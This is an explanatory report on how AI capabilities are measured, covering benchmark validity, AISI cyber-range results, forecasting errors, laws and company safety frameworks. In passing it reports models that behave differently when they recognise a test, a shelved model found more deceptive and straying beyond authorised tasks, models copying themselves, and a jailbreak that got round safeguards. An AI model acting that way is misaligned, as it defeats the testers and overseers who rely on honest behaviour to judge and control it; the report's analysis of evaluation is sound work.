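A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. GSM8K, for instance, uses school mathematics problems to measure multi-step reasoning. If a model could solve them by recognising familiar types of problem, its score would be an accurate count of correct answers but would measure recognition instead of reasoning.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

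Some of the flaws are easy to overlook. AIME, a mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model can handle awkward numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, and producing that format can itself be difficult, as it was for the copies of Qwen2.5 that scored near zero on MMLU.

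*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two standard validity checks from the social sciences to benchmarks. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should distinguish mathematics from other abilities (discriminant validity). The second check is hard to satisfy with language models. Because one general factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a mathematics test will correlate with almost any other test, whether or not it measures mathematics well.

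The gap between what a test measures and what a model can do matters most for dangerous abilities, because testing those directly would be unethical. A multiple-choice virology exam measures knowledge, but it is weak evidence about whether a model could help a beginner grow a virus in a laboratory, where much of the difficulty lies in handling equipment and noticing mistakes.

### Tests that wear out

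Even a valid test stops being useful when the best models get nearly everything right. If two models score 98% and 99% on 200 questions, they differ by two questions, which could easily be luck. If the answer key is wrong on a few questions, the better model may get the lower score. A saturated test of dangerous knowledge can confirm that a new model knows at least as much as the last one, but it can't show how much more it knows. Testers can write harder questions, but these take longer to write and mark, and METR's shortage of long tasks shows how quickly models can catch up.

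Tests also become less reliable when their questions end up in training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's problems without having seen them, and has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test. It will score 25% plus 60% of the remaining 75%, or 70%. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Balloccu and colleagues, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark items to ChatGPT in roughly a year, though this doesn't prove that anyone trained a model on them. Keeping questions private prevents most contamination, but it also stops outsiders from checking their quality.

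Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says such models "perform for the test".

### Abilities that belong to a team

Nearly all these tests examine one model at a time, but people increasingly run several agents together. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists multi-agent systems as hard to measure because they develop behaviour that no engineer programmed.

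A team of models can have an ability that all its members lack. For example, a fraud might have two stages. Model A completes the first 90% of the time and the second 5% of the time, and model B's success rates are reversed. Either model alone completes the fraud in 4.5% of attempts (0.9 × 0.05), but if each does the stage it is good at, the pair completes it in 81% (0.9 × 0.9). A tester who had measured both models on each stage separately could have predicted this result. It would be harder to predict if the models corrected each other's mistakes or split up the work in a way nobody had planned.

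More agents don't always help. One of Starace's scaffolds had the same model act as planner, worker and reviewer. On the harder questions, this beat a single agent for the Anthropic models but not for those from Google and OpenAI. Testers could examine the most likely teams of models, but not all of them. Twenty models form 190 pairs and 1,140 trios, even before anyone assigns roles, and a developer can't test its model with partners that don't exist yet.

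### Better instruments

Many researchers reply that these faults are typical of a young science. Early thermometers were also unreliable, but that didn't mean temperature couldn't be measured.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's abilities by first rating what each test question demands. It uses 18 rubrics, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. They cover abilities such as logical reasoning, fields of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the question is, which helps to allow for memorised answers. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale.

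Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands shows whether the model is likely to succeed, and why. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. An average benchmark score can't be used this way because it gives every question the same chance of success.

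Zhou and colleagues trained software to predict from these ratings whether each of 15 models would answer a given question correctly. When the software compared a question that a model got right with one that it got wrong, it gave the first the higher chance of success 84% of the time for familiar kinds of task, 81% for new tasks and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%. The ratings also showed that some tests don't measure only what they are meant to. For example, a civil service exam intended to test logical reasoning also required a good deal of almost every other ability.

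This is real progress because it predicts success on questions unlike those used to build the predictor. But the drop to 75% came on unfamiliar tests, where regulators most need help, and it was largest for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to having too few very hard questions in their collection, and larger collections may well reverse much of it. The collection also contained few tasks for agents. The OECD has published its own scales, which compare AI with human skills in nine domains, but still describes them as a beta version.

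Randomised trials with human users address validity more directly. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to attempt a realistic task with or without a model, then compare the two groups' success rates. The result shows how much the model helps people, including those who write poor prompts or believe its mistakes. For dangerous tasks, volunteers work on a harmless substitute that requires similar skills.

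Trials that compare people working with and without a model need many volunteers. Suppose that 10 of 100 volunteers succeed with the model and 5 of another 100 succeed without it. The model may have doubled the success rate, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +12 percentage points, so the result is also consistent with no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a doubling, researchers would need about 430 people in each group. A trial of that size takes months, by which time a better model may be available. Volunteers also have less time and motivation than a committed attacker, so a trial that finds no clear effect is only limited evidence of safety.

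### Which limits are permanent?

I expect better methods to remove most of the faults that make today's scores misleading. Testers can raise token limits, try several scaffolds, keep questions private and choose tasks that resemble real ones. AISI now tests models at several token budgets and is working out how to tell when a larger budget would no longer let a model complete harder tasks. Testers still won't be able to rule out rare failures, because more trials without a failure lower the highest plausible failure rate but never bring it to zero.

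Testers can never try a model with methods or partners that nobody has thought of. Unless researchers learn to read a model's abilities directly from its parameters, a claim that a model lacks an ability will hold only for the conditions they tried and very similar ones. AISI states the conditions for one of its estimates, so readers can tell what would make it out of date. It estimates that, in its own set-up and with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in its collection.

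Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing for unknown methods with a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin below the level of ability considered dangerous. The buffer's size is hard to choose because gains vary so widely. Most of the enhancements they studied improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. But training a model on examples of people following instructions matched an increase of more than 3,900 times on that one skill, and gave no gain on many other tests. A buffer wide enough for the largest gain would restrict nearly every model, while one based on the typical gain would be too small once someone found another method with such a large effect.

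## Did the ability to break into computer networks arrive suddenly in 2026?

In 2026, AI models got better at breaking into computer networks faster than the people measuring them had expected. On the hardest network built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), one OpenAI model failed every time and its successor succeeded every time. More detailed scores show a large but less abrupt gain between the two models. AISI's tests detected the ability once it existed, but its published trend would not have predicted when it would arrive.

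### How the test networks work

AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models attack them without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, has a planned route of 32 steps to control of the whole network. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. A model must finish all 32 steps to complete the range, but McFadyen and colleagues explain that the steps are grouped into nine milestones, so testers can also score partial progress. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit AISI uses to compare models on its shorter hacking tasks.

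The harder network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it tests whether a model can find its own way through a network that experts have reviewed for security. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure.

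| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted route | Yes, 32 steps | None |
| Security | Weak, without defensive tools | Many standard practices, with automated controls |
| Staff who respond to an attack | None | None |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Some internal access, because of a setup error |

The results so far are as follows.

| Network | Model | Results published (2026) | Complete runs |
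|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | By May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

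An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the December tests were run with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so they measure what the models can do, not what the public can get them to do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

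Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. This put them in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The December result is therefore good evidence of what a model can do inside a fairly secure network that nobody is watching, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could get in from outside.

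### Was the change abrupt?

When every stage of an attack has to succeed, a modest gain in reliability at each stage can greatly increase the share of attacks that succeed. Over 30 stages, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time completes about 4% of its attacks, and one that gets each right 99% of the time completes about 74%.

The step counts for The Last Ones show some of this. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview completed 22. The average rose by more than a third, while the number of complete runs rose from none to three out of ten. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps Mythos Preview completed, so its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

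The chain calculation doesn't fit these results perfectly. If all 32 steps were equally hard, and a run ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would complete the whole range about one time in five. Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten runs. That could be bad luck, since a model with those odds would fail all ten about 9% of the time. It could also be that a few steps were much harder than the rest and stopped most runs. Then a model could go from never finishing to often finishing by getting better at just those steps.

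For Zero Energy, the most useful comparison comes from the security company Irregular, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra a wider range of tasks. The figures below are from its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
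| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Results on AISI's network went from total failure to total success, but Irregular found that success rates roughly doubled on most of its tests and more than quadrupled on the easiest group. GPT-5.6 Sol already had a good deal of the ability, and The Decoder reports that it came close to completing the full simulation on The Last Ones. It did slightly better on Irregular's hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

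When the jump appears also depends on how long testers let each run continue. GPT-6 Astra's median time to solve Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, compared with 15.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have counted as failures, but at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would still have counted as successes. The ability would then have seemed to arrive in two stages. Token limits have a similar effect. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached 100 million tokens, and AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

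The change was still fast. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks on single hacking skills before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. Success rates doubled between GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, and the next major model a few months later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre titled its 2026 warning *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. "Step change" fairly describes the change for anyone defending a network, because an attack that nearly succeeds does much less harm than one that succeeds, but it overstates how abruptly the ability developed. The models improved quickly on many tasks at once, and on the hardest network that improvement appeared as a jump from 0% to 100%.

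### Could anyone have predicted it?

AISI had a trend to go on, in the 80% time horizon on its shorter hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either rate implied, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

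By a rough calculation, a forecast from the February trend would have been much too slow. AISI put the 80% time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. If that doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach about two hours in November 2026 and would not reach 20 hours, the estimated length of The Last Ones, until early 2028. In fact, two models beat a harder network on every attempt long before then.

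Part of that error probably comes from the token limit. The tests behind the trend allow only 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI says understates what models can do. Suppose, hypothetically, that a higher limit had made Sonnet 4.5's time horizon eight times as long. That is three doublings, so the predicted date for 20-hour tasks would be 14 months earlier, around the start of 2027. But the right multiplier would have been hard to choose. AISI reports that without the limit, models succeed too often for it to calculate time horizons. It has also found that newer models gain more from higher limits than older ones do, so a correction based on older models would have been too small.

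A better trend would still not have predicted when the December result would come, because AISI can't say how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Even a forecaster who knew every model's time horizon in advance wouldn't have known which horizon Zero Energy required. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote when the results came out. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year. AISI had warned in May that its trend could not show when models would reach any particular threshold.

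Part of the difficulty may be that developers weren't aiming for the ability. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skills increasingly arise without explicit training, as a by-product of general gains in programming and in working without supervision. Two facts fit this view. AISI calculates from METR's data that the time horizon for ordinary software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own figure for hacking, and two rival companies reached about the same level at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics used GPT-5.5's equal scores to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated the importance of Mythos Preview. The equal scores do suggest that Anthropic had no special secret, but they don't make the advance any smaller, since both models were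 well above AISI's earlier trend.

Neither fact is conclusive, because two companies could also have trained their models on security work at the same time. If AISI is right that hacking skills are a by-product, though, forecasters can get some warning of new ones from progress in ordinary programming. Developers would also find these skills harder to avoid, since leaving out security training wouldn't be enough to prevent them.

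OpenAI gave a warning based on tests of the model rather than a long-range forecast. In August 2026 it announced that early results for its forthcoming Astra model were so strong that the company could not rule out the "Critical" level, the highest in its safety policy. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". The announcement gave people outside the company a few months' notice before AISI published its results, which is useful for fixing known weaknesses but too short for rebuilding a large organisation's network.

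It may be easier to predict how the ability spreads than when it first appears. The Decoder puts the best models with freely downloadable weights about seven months behind the leading closed models on The Last Ones. If that gap stayed the same, open models would match Mythos Preview's April result around the end of 2026. AISI cautions that the gap it measured doesn't show whether open models will repeat the recent jumps. A run of 100 million tokens also cost less with open models, at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

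In this case, people could predict the direction of progress and, roughly, that it would be fast, but not the year in which a model would get through a secure network. Whenever their predictions were wrong, they had expected too little progress.

### Could testers measure it?

The test results for the two Astra models were clear. Twelve successes in twelve runs put the true success rate at 78% or higher, with 95% confidence. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" includes a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests something close to that, and AISI had planted no hidden route for the models to find by chance. AISI regards the result as support for OpenAI's rating, which the company had based on its own evaluations. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched it,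 so someone who needed to know whether the models were dangerous could have found out before that release.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are much less informative, for the reasons that apply to any failed test. Comparisons between models that pass every time are also less informative, but cost can partly replace the pass rate as a measure. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly better at the task even though both have perfect scores. Irregular's elite challenges can also measure further progress, because neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved them.

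A result also applies only to the version tested. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI received couldn't complete a second network, Cooling Tower. A later version completed it in three of ten attempts and doubled the first version's successes on The Last Ones. Both versions had the same name, so a safety report on the first could have misled anyone who used the second.

The largest gap in the evidence is how the models perform against defended networks. In April AISI said that undefended networks would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and it planned to add monitoring and a real-time response to attacks. Zero Energy has automated controls, but no staff who notice an intruder and act. It is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which leaves fewer ways in but also less to search through. These runs therefore can't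 show how often the models would escape detection in a real company. AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold inside it, which should at least remove the uncertainty caused by the setup error.

Poor forecasts made this measurement problem worse. AISI spent five months building a network that was meant to stay difficult for some time, but the first Astra models it tested solved it in every run that finished. To build a test that lasts, AISI's staff have to predict how capable models will be when the test is ready, and in 2026 they underestimated those capabilities.

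## What do laws and company policies assume about measuring capabilities?

Most of the rules in force in December 2026 work only if developers can detect dangerous capabilities, and few require anyone to predict them. A typical rule applies once a developer has used a certain amount of training compute or earned a certain revenue. The developer must then check for a short list of dangers and explain how it will respond. It usually also designs the tests and decides which results are too dangerous.

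### Europe starts from compute

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they are powerful enough to cause harm on a very large scale. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters exceeds this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

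A major advantage of compute as a trigger is that a developer knows in advance how much a model will use. The Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be months before there is a finished model to test.

But compute is only a rough guide to danger. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, calls the threshold a proxy that doesn't test what a model can do. Davidson and colleagues found that tools and better prompting often help more than a fivefold increase in training compute. With these aids, a model trained with a fifth of the threshold compute could match, on some tasks, an unaided model above the threshold. The European Commission could designate such a model, but only after somebody noticed what it could do. The Commission lists the threshold as under review.

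Developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that signs it agrees to do the following:

1. Define "risk tiers" for each serious danger, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the company's models must not yet have reached the highest one.
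2. Estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.
3. Run quick tests during development, at points set by, for example, the date or the compute used.
4. Carry out a full assessment before release.
5. Go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable after adding a safety margin.

Signatories must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The drafters didn't assume this list was complete, so signatories must also look for other risks, and their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and "emergent properties". This helps with unlisted dangers, though testers still have to recognise them.

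The duty to forecast is unusual, and California's law has no such duty. Companies may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions. A wide enough range would satisfy the wording but wouldn't help anyone prepare. The safety margin must allow for weak elicitation and for the accuracy of similar past assessments. The record suggests a large margin for hacking, because models have repeatedly improved faster than AISI's trend.

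Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's duties for these models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Commission's AI Office met signatories in July to discuss how information about real-world use could complement evaluations done before release.

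### American states enforce companies' own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The statute counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and involves a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks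 without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't prescribe any particular test or specify what result should stop a release. A company may rewrite the framework but must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, explains that policymakers who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, since companies must disclose what they do and officials can check some of it. For this approach to work, companies must be candid about today's tests, but the tests don't have to be very accurate.

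New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes as a first for a state. Auditors can find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but their ability to find that a test was too weak depends on how far they may question the company's methods.

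### Washington asks for early access

The federal government has no comparable statute. A June 2026 executive order directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release (S&P Global, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, is responsible for much of the testing.

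Thirty days is long enough for some tests but not others. GPT-6 Astra's median time to solve AISI's hardest network was under two days, so testers could fit in a dozen runs, but a randomised trial of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work takes months. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell which results would lead officials to object.

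| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties | Who judges the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Test during development and before release; under the Code, also forecast | The developer, subject to the Commission |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report on risk assessments | The developer |
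| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developers above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Mainly the developer |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar to California, with yearly audits from 2028 | The developer, with an outside auditor |
| Federal framework | Developers that volunteer | Give access up to 30 days before release | Government testers, by unpublished criteria |

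Tests before release may also come too late, because developers use their best models internally first, sometimes to build the next ones. Bello warns that outsiders can't see those models at all. SB 53 partly covers this by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU Code requires assessment throughout a model's development.

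### Three company frameworks

State laws hold companies to their own frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks matters. Each leading developer sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists the versions in use in November 2025, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

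OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and self-improvement. A model rated "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a level, it may treat the model as if it has. It did this for biology with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe harm. This is sensible because tests can prove that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

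Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". It also sets lower alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an alert threshold for hacking, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level.

An alert threshold works only if capabilities don't grow too much between tests. On Irregular's easiest group of FrontierCyber challenges, success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. If a company had set its alert at 40% and its danger level at 60%, and had tested only those two models, it would have had no alert until the second model was already over the danger level. Testing the second model partway through training might have caught the rise before it reached 60%.

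Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies less on passing scores. It still has capability thresholds, but Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed them. The policy instead recommends that a developer whose model reaches a threshold make a strong argument that the risk is low, using whatever evidence is available. This approach suits a field in which tests quickly become outdated, but it also makes it easier for the company to convince itself that the risk is low.

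Anthropic also does not promise to meet all of these standards alone. It says that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, so it separates what it will do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If it were clearly in the lead, it would delay a highly capable model until it had a strong safety argument, but it does not promise this unconditionally when rivals are close behind. Even a correct measurement of a capability may therefore not trigger the full response.

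### What happened when models reached the thresholds

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy depended on prediction. It required evaluations to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would still be safe after a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one field to establish this buffer, because it couldn't make confident predictions with its techniques, and had used observation and rough estimates instead. The company thought the risk was minimal, partly because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. It also disclosed that it had run some tests without basic elicitation methods, such as having the model reason step by step.

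The wording of a threshold can cause as much trouble as the test. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons had covered models that could "significantly help" certain groups create and deploy them. Bello recounts that in April 2026 the company acknowledged its new model met this wording "under a very literal reading", but said the model didn't pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May. In the current version, a model meets the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

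The new wording is more precise, and Anthropic may well be right that the old wording covered too much. But Anthropic can't expect outsiders to take its word for this when it rewrote the threshold just after its model had arguably crossed it. CeSIA, a French non-profit quoted by Bello, concluded that "a safety floor that each lab can move on its own isn't a floor."

Automated AI research has been harder still to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for this ability, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work, which its policy required only for models that crossed the threshold. Like OpenAI's precautionary ratings, this let the company act without first resolving doubts about the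 measurement.

Anthropic has since tied the threshold partly to the pace of progress. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If a normal year multiplied effective compute by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81. METR's October estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so even with privileged access to the company, METR couldn't determine with confidence whether progress had doubled.

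Independent testers don't always agree either. Bello describes a study in which researchers at Fudan University found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. The second result doesn't disprove the first, and the two groups may have defined the red line differently. If a law let developers choose both the test and the definition, a developer could reach either result.

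### The release that OpenAI's tests stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine how a model tends to behave, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

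This is good evidence that tests can change a commercial decision, even at a company under strong pressure to release. The case suited testing because the testers saw bad behaviour and didn't have to prove that something was absent. The decision offers less reassurance about a model that behaves well because it recognises the test, or one with a dangerous ability that testers fail to bring out. The standards were OpenAI's own, so another company with the same results might have gone ahead.

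### Why the government withdrew two models and let them return

The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic three months earlier had much less to do with measured capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

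On 12 June the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

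The evidence behind each step was as follows.

**Release.** According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

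**Withdrawal.** The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said the order hadn't needed review by other departments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons.

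On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a selected group of over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which suggests that officials cared more about who would use the model than about what it could do.

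The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was fully available again the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the company's agreement to detect and address security risks.

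Anthropic's strongest argument came from giving the same tasks to weaker models. It found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reports that the capabilities in Amazon's report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. The government may have had other evidence that it hasn't released.

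If the new classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors accounts for misuse. Testing the classifier against one known technique also gives little evidence of how well it would block a new one.

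More accurate capability tests would not have prevented this dispute, because both sides accepted that the underlying model was very good at hacking. They disagreed about how serious a flaw in its safeguards had to be to justify a government recall, and no published rule set that threshold. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all releases across the industry. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official quoted by CyberScoop, said the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

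The episode is also evidence against relying only on tests before release. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable before its launch, but within three days of it the government was acting on a bypass that outside researchers had found. The bypass may have been minor, but a rule that applied only before release would not have covered it.

The voluntary framework now looks less voluntary than its name suggests. Kessler told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Britain's AISI has no such leverage over American companies. According to ITPro, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so with one of its models.

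### Can evaluations carry this much weight?

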